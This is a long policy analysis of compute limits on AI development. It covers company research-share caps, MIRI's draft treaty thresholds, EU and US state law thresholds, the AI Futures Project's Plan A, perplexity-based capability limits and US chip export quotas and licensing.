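Under the August proposal, auditors check only that the company has published the work, not whether it counts as safety, on the theory that the company will not want to give away valuable advances. The November proposal counts anything that improves capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this definition has many edge cases, but argue that its exact wording matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute outside the cap.

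Publication is a good deterrent, but when it fails to deter a company, rivals receive the advance too. The November rule avoids this problem, but it makes useful safety work compete with capability research for the same 15 per cent. A company might respond by dropping the safety work most closely tied to its products.

Gan's results suggest that the problem deserves more attention than Dean and Larsen give it. Gan compares a regulator that fixes the shares in advance with one that already knows how safety research works. In the main comparison, where safety work did not advance capability, fixing the shares in advance raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety work might advance capability, the increase was up to 5.9 points under one set of assumptions, because the informed regulator could have demanded much more safety compute for the same delay.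 These figures depend on assumed risks, but they give auditors a reason to focus on how safety projects affect capability. Auditors could start with the 30 sampled projects in each disclosure.

### Foreign competitors

A cap on US companies alone might let Chinese developers catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is its roughly nine-to-one lead over China in compute, rather than its research lead of a few months, so American companies could slow their research and still deploy far more AI than Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues add in the August proposal that slower American progress would also slow China, because the models Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable.

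Parrack puts one leading American company's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Under a 15 per cent cap, the American company's research compute would equal about 52.5 per cent of the Chinese company's total compute. That would roughly match the research compute of a Chinese company that spent half its total on research, but fall short of one that spent 64 per cent. Under the August minimums, which leave at most 5 per cent for research, the American company would have about a third as much research compute as a rival spending half. Parrack's argument therefore supports a moderate cap much better than a severe one.

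The limit also depends on the United States keeping its lead in chips. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies stayed separate. In either case the regulator might have to raise the percentage for reasons unrelated to safety, so the law should specify whether it may do so.

### Antitrust exposure

Competitors that agree to do less research risk breaking antitrust law, which protects competition in innovation as well as in price. The usual proposed solution is for the government to impose the cap, so that each company is obeying a regulator rather than making an agreement with its rivals. A company may also set its own limit, provided it decides independently.

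Voluntary limits carry more antitrust risk than this suggests. Dean and Larsen hope that verified disclosures will start a "race to the top", in which companies restrain themselves because they can trust that others are doing so. Courts would have to decide whether companies were imitating each other independently or had reached an understanding, and disclosing detailed figures every two weeks would make an understanding easier to enforce. Companies could reduce the risk by giving workload data only to the auditor and publishing broad shares. Unlike a typical cartel, the cap gives customers more service today in exchange for slower improvement. That might help in court, but a company's lawyers would probably still prefer a cap set by statute.

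### Large and small fleets

The same percentage cap allows companies very different amounts of compute. Under a 15 per cent cap, a company with two million H100-equivalents could use 300,000 for capability research, while one with 200,000 could use 30,000. The ratio between the two companies stays the same, but the smaller one may no longer have enough compute for a competitive training run. The cap is hardest on a laboratory that has no product yet, because it has no customers to serve with the other 85 per cent.

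The simplest remedy is to exempt smaller developers. SB 27 would cover only developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects critics to say that the bill protects the leading companies, and answers that it would put them at a disadvantage because its main restrictions apply only to them. That is true when they compete with small rivals, but among the covered companies, the one with the most compute would still get the largest allowance, and a company that crossed the $1 billion line would have to cut its research sharply.

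Cloud companies need a separate rule under which each chip should count only towards the total of the company whose workload runs on it. Otherwise, Google could count the chips it rents to other developers as serving customers, which would increase its own research allowance, and the developer renting them might count the same chips again.

A formula could avoid both the sudden cut-off and much of the advantage of size. Suppose every developer may use 50,000 H100-equivalents for capability research, plus 10 per cent of its fleet. A company with a million could use 150,000, the same as under the 15 per cent cap. One with 200,000 could use 70,000, or 35 per cent, and one with fewer than about 55,000 would face no limit. If the largest company tripled its fleet to three million, its allowance would rise to 350,000, compared with 450,000 under the 15 per cent cap. The regulator would have to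 treat companies under common ownership as one, or a large developer could claim the basic 50,000 several times.

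## Setting compute caps in treaties and law, and changing them later

A share limit controls how a company divides its chips, but within its share the company can train a model of any size. The proposed treaties would cap the size of a training run. Laws in Europe and the United States use similar figures only to decide which developers must notify the authorities or publish safety plans. All these figures go out of date as methods and chips improve, so somebody needs the power to change them.

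### What MIRI's draft treaty prohibits and allows

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries could join.

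Article IV sorts training runs by size. A developer may do a run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must first submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits training. The draft counts either 16-bit equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce its count by using lower-precision numbers.

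Existing models stay legal. Between 50 and 100 of them had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many have published weights that nobody could withdraw. Further training of them counts as post-training, which may not exceed 10²³ FLOP per run. A developer might try to get around this limit with a series of smaller runs, since successive runs are not added together under the draft's definitions. Inspectors could refuse a series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but smaller runs need no approval.

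The technical body can also exempt work that its head considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. A medical developer that needed more compute could therefore ask for an exemption without the cap being raised for everyone else.

### The reasons for the figures

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI describes its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this amount is not enough with the methods and data available when the treaty begins. It compares the world to a driver in fog who should brake because they know there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is.

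The cap is slightly below the training compute of two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A run of that size would cost about a million dollars. MIRI left this margin partly because it expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, during which methods would improve. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

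The lower figure, 10²² FLOP, is meant to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident. Models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it.

Higher caps would be easier to monitor, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is much easier to find than one of 1,000. MIRI gave this advantage little weight, though it concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It also accepts that setting a cap too low would lose a great deal of value. The public could keep using existing models but would miss out on further improvements.

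### Who may change the figures

The draft creates two bodies. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and makes decisions by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years. The technical body may change the FLOP thresholds, but either government can veto the change.

The text is unclear about what happens if neither government reacts. Article III lets the technical body "propose" changes, while Article XIV lets it make them, subject to a veto. The emergency rule is clearer. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

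Changes to the treaty's purposes or governing bodies require a formal amendment, which the two governments adopt by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the parties would hold a review conference every three years. Other countries may attend and suggest amendments, but they have no vote unless they join the council. The technical body would gather evidence by testing models from approved runs to see what a given amount of training could now achieve.

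Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. But the rule also lets either government veto a tighter cap, which favours whichever one wants the looser limit. If the Director-General halved the cap after an alarming discovery, either government could restore the old figure a month later by withholding its approval. Even an unchanged cap would allow more capable models over time if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling. If it fell threefold a year, then by the first review conference a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

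A safer rule would let a cut stand until both governments voted to reverse it, and still require both to approve an increase. An overcautious technical body could then keep cutting, and Scher and colleagues themselves worry about officials who impose restrictions for little benefit. Limiting the size of each year's cuts would reduce that risk.

An earlier draft treaty, published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, also had a global compute cap as its main provision. It would have banned developing AI above a compute level to be agreed by the parties, and left them to create an enforcement agency in later negotiations. MIRI's draft describes the agency and gives its head power over the compute limits.

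### Thresholds in European and American law

The figures now in law do not forbid anything. Crossing one gives a developer extra duties.

| Instrument | Figure (FLOP) | What happens above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²³ (post-training) and 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Same |
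| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | State legislature, after yearly advice |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

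Article 51 of the act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes this necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to object and can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Under the emergency rule in MIRI's draft, by contrast, a change is cancelled unless it is approved.

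The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explained how to count compute but did not change the 10²⁵ figure. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is relative, so it rises with the compute used to train the original model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation. Changing it this way would have been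 faster but would have let officials extend the law to new companies without a legislative vote.

New York changed the scope of its RAISE Act before the act took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December under an agreement to replace the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

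A revenue test excludes small companies more reliably than a compute test does, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train a very capable model and avoid the strictest duties.

Whether a legal compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. MIRI's *Summary* notes that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced developers would therefore raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one concerned with a particular level of danger would lower it as methods improve. A law that requires officials to keep the threshold up to date needs to specify which purpose it serves.

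Setting a reporting threshold wrongly does less harm than setting a cap wrongly. If the threshold is too low, some companies file unnecessary reports. That is a good reason to let officials change the threshold quickly but require more agreement to raise a treaty cap.

### Rising limits in Plan A

Unlike MIRI's approach, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* would let AI progress under rising limits. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen says development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

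In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and the world temporarily stops new training runs. When training resumes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries raise a "moving capabilities ceiling" at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use AI systems of that level to work on making more powerful ones safe. Companies have to publish their training methods throughout. AI Futures does not expect governments to follow the plan.

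The scenario also sets different compute caps depending on how much of the use inspectors can see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures plan, lists three worldwide limits on inference. Customers could use 100,000 H100-equivalents with a guarantee that the provider stores neither their questions nor the model's answers, another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with no guarantee. Fully private use would therefore get about a millionth of the total. The critique objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

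Consumer chips fall outside these controls at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would act under Plan A if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could then issue tradable permits for such chips or require designs that cannot train AI. Manufacturers can plan for a trigger like this more easily than for a general power to extend the rules, because they know in advance what would set it off.

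Plan A has no comparable rule for moving the capability ceiling. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that countries would hesitate to sign a deal that settled disputes this way, especially if it let each of them destroy the other's data centres. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but MIRI's draft at least specifies who holds a veto and how long an emergency change lasts.

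### The case for lowering a cap over time

Scher and colleagues start from the premise that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. If this continued, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and do not think that anyone should.

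Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is roughly equal to two years of average progress. A schedule that lowered the cap threefold a year would not keep up with another advance of that size. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and relies on tests of new models to show when the cap should fall.

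The best reply from supporters of Plan A is that no pause lasts forever. Astral Codex Ten points out that the main US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted only a few decades and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A government might also secretly build a dangerous system with chips that inspectors miss. Plan A's inspectors would expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that building such a system with the rest would take more than a decade. If the cap kept falling, safety researchers would have to work with weak models while a hidden project caught up.

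*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, makes the related argument that more capable AI can do more of the safety research, and that spare compute lets developers choose safe methods even when they are inefficient. For example, developers could keep models that reason in readable text and make up for the lost performance with larger training runs. The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent under a well-run Plan A, 50 per cent under a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are one supporter's guesses, and they compare a well-run version of the plan with a crude version of the alternative.

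### Stockpiled hardware and the danger of a jump

Companies can still buy chips under a constant cap on training. MIRI's draft treaty lets factories keep making AI chips if inspectors can track them, and lets owners use the chips to run existing models. If the treaty then collapsed, the owners could use those chips for training.

Raising a cap gradually reduces the jump in compute when the cap ends, and lets regulators examine each generation of models before the next. Suppose a company could do a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP when a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect. If its fleet grew 3.3-fold a year, after five years it could do a three-month run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ending the cap then would allow a jump of nearly 40,000-fold, compared with a hundredfold at the start. If the cap had risen fivefold a year, it would have reached 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and ending it would allow a jump of about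 12-fold.

However, a rising cap permits the larger training runs that the treaty was meant to prevent. In this example, it would pass GPT-4's estimated total in less than two years. If a dangerous capability appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP, the gradual schedule would reach it in the third year, while the constant cap might never reach it.

Scher and colleagues partly address the stockpile by requiring a country that wants to leave their treaty to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. They admit that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted sanctions in order to build weapons. They also say that destroying chips and factories would be safer, because a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they kept the chips so that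 people could go on using today's AI.

Plan A would make the stockpile much larger. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan's new data centres to flammable buildings in a city threatened by fire. The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. It estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies these estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

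| Year in which the deal fails | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed relative to 2030 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

The exact durations are speculative, because the table assumes that one rule holds across a 10,000-fold change. But the direction of the effect matters for any limit that lets hardware grow while holding software back. Davidson adds that companies would accumulate banned training methods, which a government that broke the deal could start using at once. How much this matters depends on how dangerous it would be to have no deal. If an uncontrolled explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one would add little danger, but if the risk without a deal were 10 per cent, the stockpile could make things much worse.

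Plan A proposes making the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its chips before its rival could seize them, and both would return to a smaller reserve based on what they held before.

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation in time or follow through on punishing it. China would have to give up its own data centres to punish the United States, which would leave it relatively weaker. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves. The AI Futures Project's co-author also treats collapse of the deal as a serious risk, citing a colleague's estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that it breaks down or significantly degrades within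 ten years.

Davidson tentatively prefers to hold hardware fixed at first and let AI improve through software. If this proves a mistake, governments can build more data centres, but they would find it very hard to destroy ones that the economy had come to depend on. The main objections are that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and that efficient new methods may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson acknowledges both and is unsure which approach is safer. Larsen accepts that building more compute is wise only under certain conditions, which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists as a large benefit from moving quickly, reliable verification and a reliable way to destroy the chips.

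Davidson's point about reversibility is persuasive for hardware, but it does not settle how large a training run should be. A treaty could limit chips and training runs separately, letting the chip stock grow only as fast as permitted uses require and lowering the cap on training runs when tests show that methods have improved. Raising the training cap later would then release only a small amount of spare capacity. This would not work if hidden projects were the main danger, because legal projects would slow down while hidden ones continued.

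### Limits on capability, with perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limit would change over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity is pretraining loss expressed on a different scale.

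The formula for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would take the form of a minimum.

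A developer can use smaller runs to estimate its model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and stop a run that is about to pass the limit. MIRI explained in 2025 that it had not relied on such forecasts because they assume that methods and data stay the same, and because perplexity means little unless it is linked to what a model can do in the world.

The levels would need frequent review. Suppose the next limit were set at a log-perplexity 0.05 below that of the current best model. A developer would take more than two years to reach it at OpenAI's average pace from 2022 to early 2026, but less than four months at the pace since then. A conference every three years would be too infrequent to adjust such a limit, and even a quarterly review might be only just frequent enough.

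Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December. He published the company's own figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate. Besides the objection, described earlier, that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, Kaplan warned that the measure is easy to game. For example, a company could leave text resembling the test out of its training data. The model would then predict the test badly but could still do dangerous work.

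Secret test texts held by an outside body would make this harder, though they would not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. A supporter of the proposal could answer that a regulator need not rely on perplexity alone. It could use a FLOP cap to decide which runs may start, perplexity to decide when pre-training must stop, and tests of the finished model to decide whether the company may go on to the next level. The regulator would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and it should not leave that decision to the companies waiting to pass a level.

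## Setting national and company quotas through chip export licences

An export licence limits the chips a foreign buyer can get, whereas a treaty cap would limit the size of a training run. A licence is a compute entitlement because it covers a set number of chips for a named buyer in a named place, subject to conditions and an expiry date.

Unlike the expiry date of a supercomputer grant, the expiry date of a chip export licence ends only the period for shipping, and the buyer keeps any chips that arrive before then. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences within the US Commerce Department, therefore has little chance to shrink an entitlement after delivery. It can refuse the next licence, or enforce conditions on how the buyer uses, resells or moves chips already delivered.

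### The AI Diffusion Framework

An export licence covers one transaction, so a quota requires someone to add up the licensed exports and limit the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most complete design for doing this. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it four months later.

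Companies based in 18 partner countries, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could mostly buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country received a quota, including India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and several members of the European Union.

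The bureau set the quotas in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 (990 × 16), so dividing a quota by 15,840 converts it into H100-equivalents.

| Entitlement | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
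| Country allocation with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 99,700 |
| Approved national company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national company, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 99,900 |
| Approved national company, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 269,700 |
| Approved national company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,700 |

The small-order exception let a buyer import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The limit applied to the total that the buyer's whole corporate group imported from all suppliers. The bureau counted only licensed chips towards the country allocation, so these imports did not reduce it.

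Larger orders needed a licence. The bureau's default was to grant it until the country reached its allocation and to refuse it after that. All chips licensed since the start of 2025 counted towards the allocation, except any that had since failed, left the country or otherwise gone out of use. Each application had to include a firm purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. Both rules made it harder for a company to reserve quota it might never use.

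If three companies in one country applied for 30,000, 15,000 and 8,000 H100s, in that order, the bureau would approve the first two orders, leaving 4,900 chips. The third company could cut its order to 4,900 or rely on small orders instead. It could also ask its government to negotiate a larger allocation, which the United States could as much as double in return for assurances that the country would protect the chips. The licence application had a field for naming the foreign officials the bureau should contact.

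The third company could instead become an approved data-centre operator with its own allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips exported to approved companies would not count against the country's quota. A company that met the security standards could therefore have more than six times as many chips by 2027 as all the unapproved buyers in its country combined. This gave companies a strong reason to seek approval, which was one of the bureau's aims.

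### Limits on where approved companies could build

Each national approval in the table covered one company in one country and required an agreement between that country's government and the United States. Companies from the United States and the partner countries could instead apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed group.

Under these global approvals, a company could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total at home. An American company with two million H100-equivalents could therefore place up to a million abroad, including up to 500,000 outside the partner countries, with at most 140,000 in any one non-partner country. These amounts would rise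 in proportion to its fleet.

The Framework contained both kinds of entitlement. The country allocation was fixed for three years, so it would shrink as a share of the world's AI computing power. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, the share would fall from about 0.3 per cent in January 2026 to about 0.03 per cent two years later.

The national company allocation grew eightfold on a published schedule. The bureau based the schedule on its forecast of the largest training clusters, and set each figure about 12 months behind the frontier. The allocation for the end of 2026 therefore implies that the bureau expected the largest cluster at the end of 2025 to have about 270,000 H100-equivalents. By then, Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. Anthropic may not have used all of that capacity to train a single model, but the forecast was probably too low, and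 approved companies would have fallen further behind the frontier than the bureau intended. The bureau planned annual reviews, but only to set allocations for the years after 2027.

### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the government dropped the Framework amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Both groups' interests are fairly clear from the rule text.

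For chip makers, the Framework capped sales to most countries and added paperwork even for friendly buyers. The bureau expected trade in AI chips to continue "largely unimpeded", because the controls targeted quantities large enough to train frontier models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went further and presented the rule as simplifying licensing for large and small orders. It also argued that the world's AI should run on American technology. A quota works against that aim if buyers who reach it turn to non-American suppliers, although large buyers could instead seek approved status.

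Under the quotas, Luxembourg and India received the same allocation, although India has roughly 2,000 times as many people. The bureau also treated members of the European Union differently, counting France and Germany as partner countries but not Poland and Portugal. The bureau said it chose partners based on whether a government had measures to stop chips being diverted and whether its companies would use AI to advance interests that government shared with the United States.

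The country allocation did not limit how much compute a country could host, because approved companies' chips did not count against it. Anybody in the country could also still use American models over the internet. But a country without an agreement with Washington could not get national approvals for its own companies. It might have plenty of compute on its territory, but companies from the United States and the partner countries would own most of it. Hosting that compute was a poor substitute for domestic ownership if a government wanted control over its own AI systems.

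### Negotiated amounts in the Gulf

In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the bureau told its enforcement officers not to enforce the Framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the bureau promised a replacement. Two individual approvals came first. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The wording seems to mean 35,000 each.

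Each company's 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to 87,500 H100s at the 8-bit arithmetic ratio of 2.5 H100s per GB300. That is 75 per cent more than the Framework's basic allocation for a whole country. At the 4-bit ratio of 3.8, they are equivalent to 133,000 H100s. The Framework would have allowed an approved national company 99,900 at that time, so the negotiated amount was about 12 per cent smaller at the 8-bit ratio and a third larger at the 4-bit ratio.

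The bigger difference is that the Framework's schedule would have raised an approved company's allocation to 319,700 by 2027 without a new request. The Commerce Department promised continued support for exports to the region but set no timetable for increases, so G42 and Humain will presumably have to negotiate again. Its approvals are conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the bureau was still discussing with the companies when it announced the approvals.

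The approvals were also linked to investment, though the terms are unclear. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy", which took shape when President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and the parties signed AI agreements worth many billions of dollars. On the day of the announcement, the UAE's ambassador pointed to his country's investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip manufacturing (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). But the Commerce Department names only security and reporting as conditions, and neither government's statement gives a number of chips per dollar invested.

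A published ratio of chips to investment would at least let other countries work out how much they would have to invest. If the United States released 1,000 chips for every $100 million invested, for example, a country would have to invest $3.5 billion to get 35,000 chips. But such a ratio would favour rich buyers over safe ones, so the licensing government would still need a separate security test.

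### Volume limits on sales to China

In January 2026 the bureau made it possible to sell some advanced chips to China, sales that the Framework would have continued to block. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a new chip designed to fit just under the limits would not qualify.

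Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, up to 200,000 could go to China. Because an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, that would be four times the Framework's allocation for a country such as India. The bureau may refuse any application, even one within the limit.

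Because the quota is tied to one product, it rises while American customers buy that chip and stalls once they move on to newer ones. The quota would fall if the bureau counted only recent shipments. This suits a policy of keeping China a generation behind, but the exporter has some influence over the quota because it can cut the old chip's price to sell more at home.

Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia,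 for example, still faces a presumption of denial.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Chinese companies could avoid the limits on buying chips by renting them abroad. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that chips meant for a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever the company operated. The guidance did not cover data centres that had Chinese customers but belonged to someone else.

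The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers that case. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The bureau reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

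Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, and it seems to count all customers from the embargoed countries together. If so, an operator that rented 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another would need a licence. Unlike the Framework, which let approved companies rent out chips for inference, this rule covers inference as well as training.

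The threshold still leaves room for evasion. At the rate of use assumed earlier, 750 H100s can perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, roughly a third of the estimate for training GPT-4. A Chinese developer could also rent 750 from each of ten unconnected operators. It would find it difficult to train one model across the ten sites, but not to serve customers or generate training data from them.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre later starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". This partly solves the problem that a licence loses its force after delivery. However, the main penalty is the loss of future chips, which is a weak threat to an operator that needs no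 more. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up linked sites. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports them. These countries therefore have licensing again but no published allocation. The bureau also warns that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls if governments tolerate evasion.

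### A published formula or case-by-case licences

A formula should make planning easier, and the bureau said it published three years of figures for predictability. A company could see in January 2025 how many chips it might have in 2027 and design a data centre to match. That certainty lasted four months. The bureau took another 18 months to repeal the Framework formally, in the same November 2026 rule, and Morrison Foerster describes confusion in the meantime about which parts still applied. Companies can rely on a published quota only if the government stays committed to it, and the administration that published this one was in its last week.

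Formulas are probably faster for ordinary buyers. Under the Framework, a university that wanted 500 chips needed no licence, and a larger buyer could expect approval while its country had quota left. The Gulf companies waited about six months after the May agreements for approval. Approval under the Framework would not have been quick either, because companies had to pass an "intensive application process" involving several departments.

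Case-by-case licensing gives the United States more bargaining power, because it can ask each buyer for something different. It also favours buyers that have something to offer. The UAE can point to its investments in American industry, but a poorer country with equally good security has less to trade. The Framework's equal starting amount for every country was crude, but small countries could get it without high-level negotiations.

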